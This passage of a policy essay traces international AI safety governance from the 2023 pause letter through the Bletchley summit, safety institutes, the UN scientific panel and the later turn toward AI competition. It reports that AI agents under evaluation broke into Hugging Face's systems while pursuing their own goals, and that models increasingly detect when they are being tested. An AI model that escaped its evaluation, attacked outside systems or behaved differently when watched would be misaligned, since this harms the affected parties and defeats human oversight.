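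Critics also said the appeals served the AI companies' interests. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the pause letter advertised AI by exaggerating its powers and gave companies an excuse to keep their models secret. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that the executives who signed the extinction statement were well placed to gain from the rules they were proposing. They argued that if those executives believed the statement, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

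Brauner and Chan answered that most signers were academics with no job in the industry. This is a good reply to doubts about the signers' motives, but sincere professors' signatures can still help companies. The critics feared regulation that only large companies could afford to comply with, and governments mostly didn't impose it. Britain passed no AI law, and the American executive order required only reports from developers of models larger than any then in existence.

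The companies got a good deal of control over the terms of their cooperation. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that British officials asked the laboratories for full access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The laboratories refused, and the officials dropped the request because they needed the companies' goodwill to test anything. They could still run most of the tests they wanted through a chat window.

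Some critics thought a pause was impractical. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and that the know-how was already widespread. The Future of Life Institute replied that the pause would affect only the few developers with the largest projects, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It suggested that the amount of computation used to train a model was a reasonable measure of its power. Lawmakers later adopted that measure, though other researchers were also recommending it in 2023. The signers had asked for verification but did not explain how one government could check another country's laboratories, which was also the hardest question in 1946.

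### Britain, March to November 2023

In early 2023, the British government's policy was to interfere with AI as little as possible. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of the country's AI regulation, describes a "pro-innovation" approach in which existing regulators would supervise uses of AI but not the models themselves. The government confirmed this approach in a white paper on 29 March, the day Fortune reported the pause letter. Ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

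In April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage businesses to adopt safe and reliable models. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design it, according to TIME. He later led the negotiations at the summit and is the clearest case of a policy entrepreneur in this episode.

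On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security "to existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures and ways for countries to work together (UK Government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). On 26 May he met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company (UK Government, *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai*, 2023). The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk on 30 May.

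In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter, to run it. That month Sunak told a technology conference that the pioneers of AI were warning about "the most extreme risks of all", and that the three companies had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reports that officials did not yet know what that access meant in practice.

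By October 2023, Rishi Sunak was pressing other countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, 2023). On 26 October he quoted the extinction statement in full in a speech at the Royal Society (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He told his audience not to lose sleep over extinction and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act when the biggest developers gave such warnings. He announced the world's first AI Safety Institute and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

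### How much was already under way

In his speech, Sunak listed the £100 million taskforce first among his responses to the experts' warning, but the government had funded it a month before the extinction statement came out. The funding came after the pause letter, but ministers had justified it mainly as a way to promote growth.

The idea for the summit probably also predates the statement. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London, though on ethics. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three company heads raised the idea with Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead it. According to TIME, Sunak invited them to the November summit when they met on 24 May, before the statement was published.

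According to TIME, two people with knowledge of the meeting said that Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the declaration was not published until six days later. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, since the Center had to collect the signatures before publishing them. Or the two people, speaking long afterwards, may have confused this meeting with a later conversation. Either way, the official record published on the day of the meeting mentions "existential threats". The company heads had therefore discussed those risks with the Prime Minister in private before they signed anything in public.

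The taskforce's change of purpose is the best candidate for an effect of the two appeals. In April it focused mostly on British capabilities, but by the end of June it focused mostly on safety and was led by a man who had signed the pause letter. This fits Haas's account of experts in official posts. But the private meetings in May could also explain the change, as could the arrival of GPT-4, which alarmed both scientists and ministers. Haas recommended comparing countries, but that is hardly possible here because ministers everywhere could read the same texts on the same day.

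We can be more confident that neither appeal changed Britain's position on regulation. The government thought rules for large models were premature in March and still thought so in October. Just after the summit, its AI minister said it planned no AI bill for the next session of Parliament, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

Public opinion seems to have mattered little. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future, but the British government didn't appear to be seeking votes. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) thought the summit was unlikely to win many. He suspected that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, saw AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy, but also believed he was sincere. Both motives would have made Sunak receptive to a warning from famous scientists.

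### The Bletchley summit and the first safety institutes

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the declaration, the participating governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", close to the wording Sunak had wanted, but did not mention extinction.

Campaigners had set their own standard a few weeks earlier in *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk. It rated voluntary measures that ignored extinction as insufficient, an agreed acknowledgement of extinction risk as adequate, and concrete measures to minimise it as excellent. By that standard, Bletchley fell just short of adequate.

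Governments and companies also agreed on a loose plan for testing new models before and after release. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), countries promised to develop state-led testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies agreed to support "appropriate" independent evaluation of their next models. Carnegie Endowment overstated this as a joint commitment by 28 governments to test advanced models before release. Only about ten governments and the European Union backed the plan, and China was not among them.

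China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Some Conservatives had wanted to exclude China from the summit, and British officials were not sure it would accept an invitation. Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, and he defended the invitation in his October speech. Beijing had its own reasons to attend, having published an initiative on global AI governance two weeks before the summit. Chinese professors had signed the extinction statement, but there is no sign that their signatures influenced either government's decision.

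The declaration and the testing plan are non-binding. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, is a standing body. Its first mandate was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. TIME put its funding at about ten times that of its American counterpart. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. It often did not publish its results, and it did not say whether companies had acted on them.

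The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute at the Bletchley summit, right after Britain announced its own. A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* wondered why the two countries had not founded one together. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) lists six more countries that had followed by late 2025: Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments launched a network to connect the institutes. Governments also agreed at Bletchley to commission a scientific report on advanced AI, led by Bengio.

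### Brussels, Washington, the G7 and the United Nations

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before either appeal. A committee of the European Parliament backed rules for large general-purpose models on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament approved them in June. In later negotiations, lawmakers added stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models passed at the time. If the extinction statement influenced the Act at all, it probably did so by encouraging these stricter duties, though researchers' arguments for regulating frontier models could explain them equally well.

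Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual State of the Union speech on 13 September. Quoting the statement was not itself a policy action. In the same speech, she proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Sunak made much the same proposal in October, and the scientific report from Bletchley was a modest version of it.

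The White House met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, almost four weeks before the extinction statement. On 21 July, seven companies promised Biden that they would test models before release, share information about risks and develop watermarks. The government only announced these promises, which were not binding rules. Biden's executive order of 30 October did bind developers, requiring them to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. However, it applied only to companies in the United States, and the next president could cancel it. American policy towards China had already become more competitive. In October 2022 the government had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and neither appeal led it to reconsider.

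The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May and called for "guardrails" on advanced AI, according to a timeline in Verdict. The talks they started there became the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers at the end of October. On 24 May, Sunak and his visitors were already referring to the G7's agreement, so the extinction statement cannot have started the process.

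On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, which Britain called while it held the presidency. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the extinction statement, briefed the Council along with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, told members that AI's own creators were warning of existential risks. Having a signer brief the Council gave the campaigners an unusually direct route to governments, but the Council took no decision.

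### What the letter did not get, and what survives in 2026

No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Companies later released models far more capable than GPT-4, and the British institute tested some of them before release.

The signers of the pause letter had more success with their other requests, though it often didn't last. The EU gave the Commission powers over general-purpose models, which comes closest to the new regulator they wanted. Biden's reporting rule partly met their call to track large computing projects, until President Donald Trump cancelled it in January 2025. The Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability the same year. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, but had not delivered them by July 2025, according to Ritchie and colleagues.

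| Result in 2023 | Response level | Under way before 30 May? | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute | Standing body | The taskforce was; its focus on safety was not | Still testing models, as the AI Security Institute |
| US AI Safety Institute | Standing body | No | Still testing models, under a new name |
| Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding commitment | Probably, as a plan for a summit | The summits continue |
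| G7 Hiroshima process | Non-binding commitment | Yes | Companies report on how they follow the code |
| Security Council meeting | Words | No | Led to no resolution |
| US companies' promises | Words | Talks had begun | Congress has not made them law |
| US executive order | Binding rule, at home only | Unclear | Trump cancelled it in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Binding rules | Yes, since 2021 | In force |

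The G7's code has lasted partly because the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began collecting the companies' reports. The network of safety institutes still existed in late 2025, but Rachovitsa notes that the United States had not taken part in its second and third joint tests. The British institute still has access to the leading models, but it depends on the companies' consent, as it did when officials gave up asking for the weights.

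## Leading scientists in international AI forums

After 2023, some of the scientists who had signed the extinction statement chaired government-commissioned reports, sat on advisory panels and agreed joint texts with colleagues from other countries. A scientist who drafts a report every year has more chances to be heard than one who signs a single open letter. The influence of this work is also easier to trace, because researchers can compare what the scientists wrote with what governments later signed.

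Five scientists appear repeatedly in international AI forums. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Andrew Yao, who also won the Turing Award, is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, is a professor at Tsinghua.

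| Scientist | International AI Safety Report 2026 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | UN scientific panel | Singapore Consensus 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Chair | Signer | Co-chair | Steering committee |
| Hinton | Senior adviser | Signer | None | None |
| Russell | Senior adviser | Signer | None | Steering committee |
| Yao | Senior adviser | Signer | None | Steering committee |
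| Zhang | Senior adviser | Signer | None | Steering committee |

The same people work in several forums, so similar wording in two forums' documents is weak evidence that independent groups reached the same conclusion.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chaired the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, shortly before the AI summit in New Delhi.

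Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated experts to advise on the second edition. The countries include China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States. The US government backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, then declined to endorse the final version.

A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and outside specialists review early drafts. The national nominees, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a combined draft, and the writers act on comments "where appropriate". Bengio has ultimate responsibility. The nominees give only technical feedback, so a government can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. This also means that no government has agreed to any of the text, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

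The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025 and deals only with risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It reports that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Safety tests had also become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested.

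In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but this finding was soon out of date. In July, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, concluded in September that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

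The two groups also define loss of control differently. The safety report uses the term for a situation with no clear path back to control, which did not arise in July because people stopped the agents. The UN panel uses it for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A minister who quotes both documents could easily think they contradict each other more than they do.

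Governments have used the report mainly as a common reference at summits. In New Delhi, Bengio opened a panel on the report that included the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). British and Indian ministers wrote forewords that make no commitments for their governments, and each found support in the report for something their government already wanted. The British minister expected a shared understanding of AI to build trust and enable adoption, while the Indian minister stressed fair access to computing power and data.

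In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose bad rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) used the phrase in its Preliminary Report in July 2026, citing the safety report, and the UN (2026) then included the idea in its press announcement. Bengio helped to lead both the safety report and the panel, so this is a case of a scientist carrying an idea from one forum to the next, though it does not show whether governments have adopted the idea.

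### Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring scientists together without their governments. Non-profit groups organise the meetings, and the scientists sign a short statement as individuals. IDAIS lists four statements up to July 2025:

- Oxford, October 2023. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the scientists called for coordinated global action and asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.
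- Beijing, March 2024. This statement drew red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do.
- Venice, September 2024. The scientists called AI safety a global public good and asked states to prepare together for emergencies.
- Shanghai, July 2025. The meeting dealt with the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and the scientists asked for red lines that countries could verify.

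Yao signed the first three statements, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the dialogues' list of participants. Both also attended the Shanghai dialogue.

The Beijing red lines set five limits on AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should unduly increase its own power. No system should greatly help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, and none should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth red line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they would cross the other four.

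The Venice statement described how governments might enforce such limits. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines, and an international body would coordinate those authorities. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that, over time, this body could set standards, check how each country applied them, and make market access depend on compliance. The entry for the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, adds that the scientists wanted independent research on how to verify safety claims.

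If the dialogues influenced any official text, the best candidate is the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. In it, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that AI could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, for example through deception or through replication without "explicit human approval", which is close to the scientists' wording. But the ministers also used the technical term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which was already in use among researchers who test AI models, some of whom advised the British government. Those researchers are at least as likely a source as the dialogues. China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not sign the statement, so the wording did not bridge the divide that the dialogues are meant to bridge.

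The communication channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 may be a second sign of the scientists' influence, since it resembles the emergency arrangements proposed at Venice. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave both governments a strong reason to set up the channel anyway. Without a document from before the decision that links it to the Venice proposal, the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

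The break-in also came close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks. No government had written that line into law, so crossing it would have had no legal consequence.

Singapore runs a forum that also includes companies and officials. Its government held the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and again in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of the second meeting and lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from the safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, but no one from the American institute.

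The participants could agree because they discussed what to study rather than what to prohibit. Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and countries often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, even while competing on capabilities, and can pool much of it with little downside. The first edition grouped the research into assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. The second added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

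The Singapore Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", and it obliges nobody to fund the research. It also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, developers lack incentives to use those methods, and a research agenda does little to change that.

### The red-lines call and the UN panel

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Bengio and Hinton, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it at the UN General Assembly. The signers asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Unlike the Beijing scientists, they left the choice of lines to governments.

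That same week AI Safety Connect, a group that organises talks around UN and summit meetings, held an event on where the lines should be. Policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India took part, but no American official spoke, according to Axios (2025). At a Security Council debate, the United States opposed every multilateral initiative on governing AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any such lines.

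In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed without a vote to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel produces yearly reports and shorter briefs on particular topics, and governments discuss them at the Dialogue, an annual meeting.

Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms on 12 February 2026. Such appointments usually pass without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. According to the UN, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and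 Ukraine abstained. About 70 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The objection was to the UN's role and came before the panel had written anything. Most American allies disagreed. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and a group of other countries including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Ukraine also supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close ties to state institutions.

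Bengio and Ressa became the co-chairs. Ressa's case shows that a campaigner can gain a formal position within months, although she now co-chairs a body whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. The members also include two Americans and two Chinese researchers. All 40 members serve as individuals.

The panel first met on 3 March and released its Preliminary Report within four months. The members found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they have not. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from company codes to binding laws, and found that few people measure whether they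 work.

The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so the panel's members cannot examine human control over military AI. The American Treasury Secretary reported an understanding between the two presidents on that subject in November.

The panel took a stronger line in its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in than it had in July. It raised the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, and no longer only of how companies govern themselves, because a failure in one place could spread across borders. Collective security is part of the UN's founding purpose, so a government that accepted this description would find it harder to argue that the UN should have no role in AI.

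Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States attended, five months after voting against the panel, but sent a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The meeting produced a summary by its two chairs, who observed four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network, the first two are AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks, and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. The summary records the chairs' own impressions, so it does not commit any delegation to its wording.

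On the four-level scale of government responses, the panel and the Dialogue are standing bodies, and what they have produced so far is words.

### The climate comparison

People often compare the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. The United Nations University (2025) calls the IPCC the international community's main vehicle for consensus on climate change. The IPCC's record suggests the most that the AI panel could achieve.

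The IPCC has clearly shaped what governments say. In 2018 it reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. Three years later, nearly 200 governments wrote almost the same figures into the Glasgow Climate Pact, and many also adopted national net-zero targets. Its effect on their actions is much less certain. Global fossil fuel emissions have continued to reach new records, and where emissions have fallen, cheap solar power and domestic politics could also explain the decline.

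Much of the IPCC's influence on language probably comes from its procedure. Scientists draft the summary for policymakers, and government delegates then approve it line by line. A delegate whose government has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it at the next climate conference. Neither the UN panel nor the safety report has such an approval step. In Haas's terms for expert influence, AI scientists can advise officials, but officials have not had to formally endorse the advice.

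Going without line-by-line government approval has advantages. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate has become more political. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. Those countries wanted a modest link between governments and the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely won. An approval process would have given the United States, which voted against the panel's members, a chance to hold up the text. Without it, the panel could report on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened. AI changes so fast that this speed is probably worth more than government endorsement, but without that endorsement the panel's wording will enter treaties more slowly than the IPCC's did,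 if at all.

### Objections to the experts

Critics question the UN panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. Britain's delegate had asked in February for the panel to publish its working procedures, but in July Tucker and colleagues still could not tell how the members chose their topics or settled disagreements. They saw no evidence of capture, and they appear to want the panel to work, since Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed it.

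Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. On 25 September, four days after the panel's brief on the break-in, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that dislikes one of the panel's findings now has an easy reason to ignore it. The donors' money does not make the brief's findings wrong, though, particularly as they were unflattering to OpenAI.

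The experts may also care about different things from the governments they advise. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Preliminary Report emphasized catastrophic risk, which mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and covered the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first, according to Brookings. For many developing countries, the urgent problem is that they have too little AI. A panel that wants their votes for limits on frontier models will probably also have to help them get access to AI.

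Leading researchers also disagree in public. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence nonsense. An official who opposes new rules can therefore cite a scientist as eminent as those who want them. LeCun is not on the UN panel or among the listed contributors to the safety report or the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The July break-in weakened the sceptics' case, since the agents pursued their own goals outside a laboratory, but it did not show how far such behaviour could go.

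The forums deal with this disagreement in different ways. The dialogues gather people who already share the worry, so they can write red lines easily, but others can easily discount them. The safety report includes critics. Sayash Kapoor, who attacked the 2023 pause letter, is in its writing group. His co-author Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, as is Alondra Nelson, who wanted equal attention to present harms. Such a mixed group can agree only on more cautious conclusions, but these are more persuasive to a doubtful minister. The UN panel is mandated to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet its Preliminary Report says only that it represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to lay out the competing views and the evidence for each.

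All of these bodies also need a host. Britain commissioned the safety report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, as IISD notes. The writers had full control of the content, and the report was published despite the American withdrawal, but the British government could end the series by closing the secretariat if it lost interest. Singapore's government supplied most of the secretariat for its consensus and had a seat on the steering committee. The Beijing and Shanghai dialogues could not have met without the Chinese authorities' tolerance. The UN panel depends on donors and on a secretariat inside the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote. The panel's first full report is due before the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

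## The turn from AI safety to AI competition in 2024 and 2025

While scientists drafted reports on AI risk, many of the officials who received them became more interested in winning a technological race. The change was abrupt in the United States, where most of it came with a new president in January 2025. It began earlier in Europe but was smaller. Officials' speeches changed more than the work of the government bodies that test AI models, and some cooperation with China never stopped.

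### Three summit texts

After Bletchley, governments held AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a text of roughly similar length, so the number of times each text uses the word "safety" is a crude measure of how much governments were willing to emphasise safety together.

| Text | Endorsed by | Uses of "safety" | China | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
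| Paris, February 2025 | 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They backed the creation of more AI safety institutes and took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by AI companies to manage severe risks.

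The Paris priorities were mostly about spreading AI's benefits, and covered access for poorer countries, open systems, jobs and AI's energy use. The count for Paris comes from a near-final draft dated 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In it, participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but made no new safety promises.

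In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), governments took note of a series of platforms and guidelines and used the word "voluntary" ten times. Their one paragraph on risk concerns "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and relies on industry's own measures. The summit also brought India a $200 billion boost, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

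These counts exaggerate the change somewhat. India chose the themes in New Delhi and wanted wider access to computing power, and a text that 87 governments will accept is usually blander than one written for ten. The word may also never have meant the same thing to all of them. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of which terms occur together in official American, European and Chinese documents, found that the three governments share words such as "safety" and "risk" but attach them to different priorities. If so, governments agreed less in 2023 and 2024 than the texts suggested, and the later loss of agreement was smaller too.

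### Why Washington and London did not sign in Paris

The United States gave no reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. The US government probably objected in part to the statement's support for UN work on AI. In the draft, participants reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and a year later the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text, which mentions neither body.

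The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government agreed with much of the text but did not sign because it thought the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what exactly the government disagreed with.

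The official reason looks incomplete because Britain later endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains even less about global governance and only a short paragraph on security. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Trump administration, but Britain and the United States have taken the same side at all four summits. Britain was also trying to stay on good terms with Washington in the week of the Paris meeting, when Trump imposed tariffs on steel.

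### What officials and company heads said

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He wanted American technology to be the world's gold standard and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He invited other countries to copy the American approach and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

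American business groups and free-market think tanks welcomed Vance's speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". DW reported that President Emmanuel Macron defended regulation in his closing address, after Vance had left, but also favoured cutting red tape.

Three days later, Britain's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it at all costs. The institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to others, and a new team would work on crime. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks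 to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) cited Yoshua Bengio's safety report on the danger from AI models themselves.

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it would go on testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. It would also assess rivals' AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. FedScoop thought its main role was more or less the same. That is true of its testing, but the US had brought the institute into an international network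 and was now also telling it to resist other countries' rules.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and compares it to the space race, according to the extracts in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by the Washington think tank CNAS. It has three parts: removing regulation, building data centres and power supply, and international diplomacy. The third part aims to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, tighten export controls, and counter Chinese influence in bodies such as the UN and the G7.

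Even so, the document did not dismiss the risks. It called for CAISI to test frontier models for dangers to national security and for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. It also proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Company heads changed their message too. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that government intervention would be "critical" (O'Brien, 2023). He proposed a federal agency to license and audit the riskiest models (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025 he told senators that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", though he still wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Tech Policy Press, transcript and summary). Microsoft's president and the heads of the chip supplier AMD and the computing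 provider CoreWeave also testified. Axios (2025) described all four as pressing for minimal regulation and maximum government support.

The first hearing belonged to a series called "Oversight of AI", while a different committee, under Republican control, called the second "Winning the AI Race". Different questions could explain some differences in testimony. But Altman addressed at both hearings whether companies should need approval before release, and he reversed his position.

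Systematic evidence is more limited than these examples suggest. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a close reading of statements by AI executives, also describes a move from safety to "action", but its findings depend on its author's interpretation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) sorts the testimony at all six "Oversight of AI" hearings into themes. It covers only 2023 and 2024, so it provides a baseline but no later measurement. Repeated surveys of foreign policy professionals would help show how many officials changed their minds rather than just their vocabulary.

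### Testing the causes by timing

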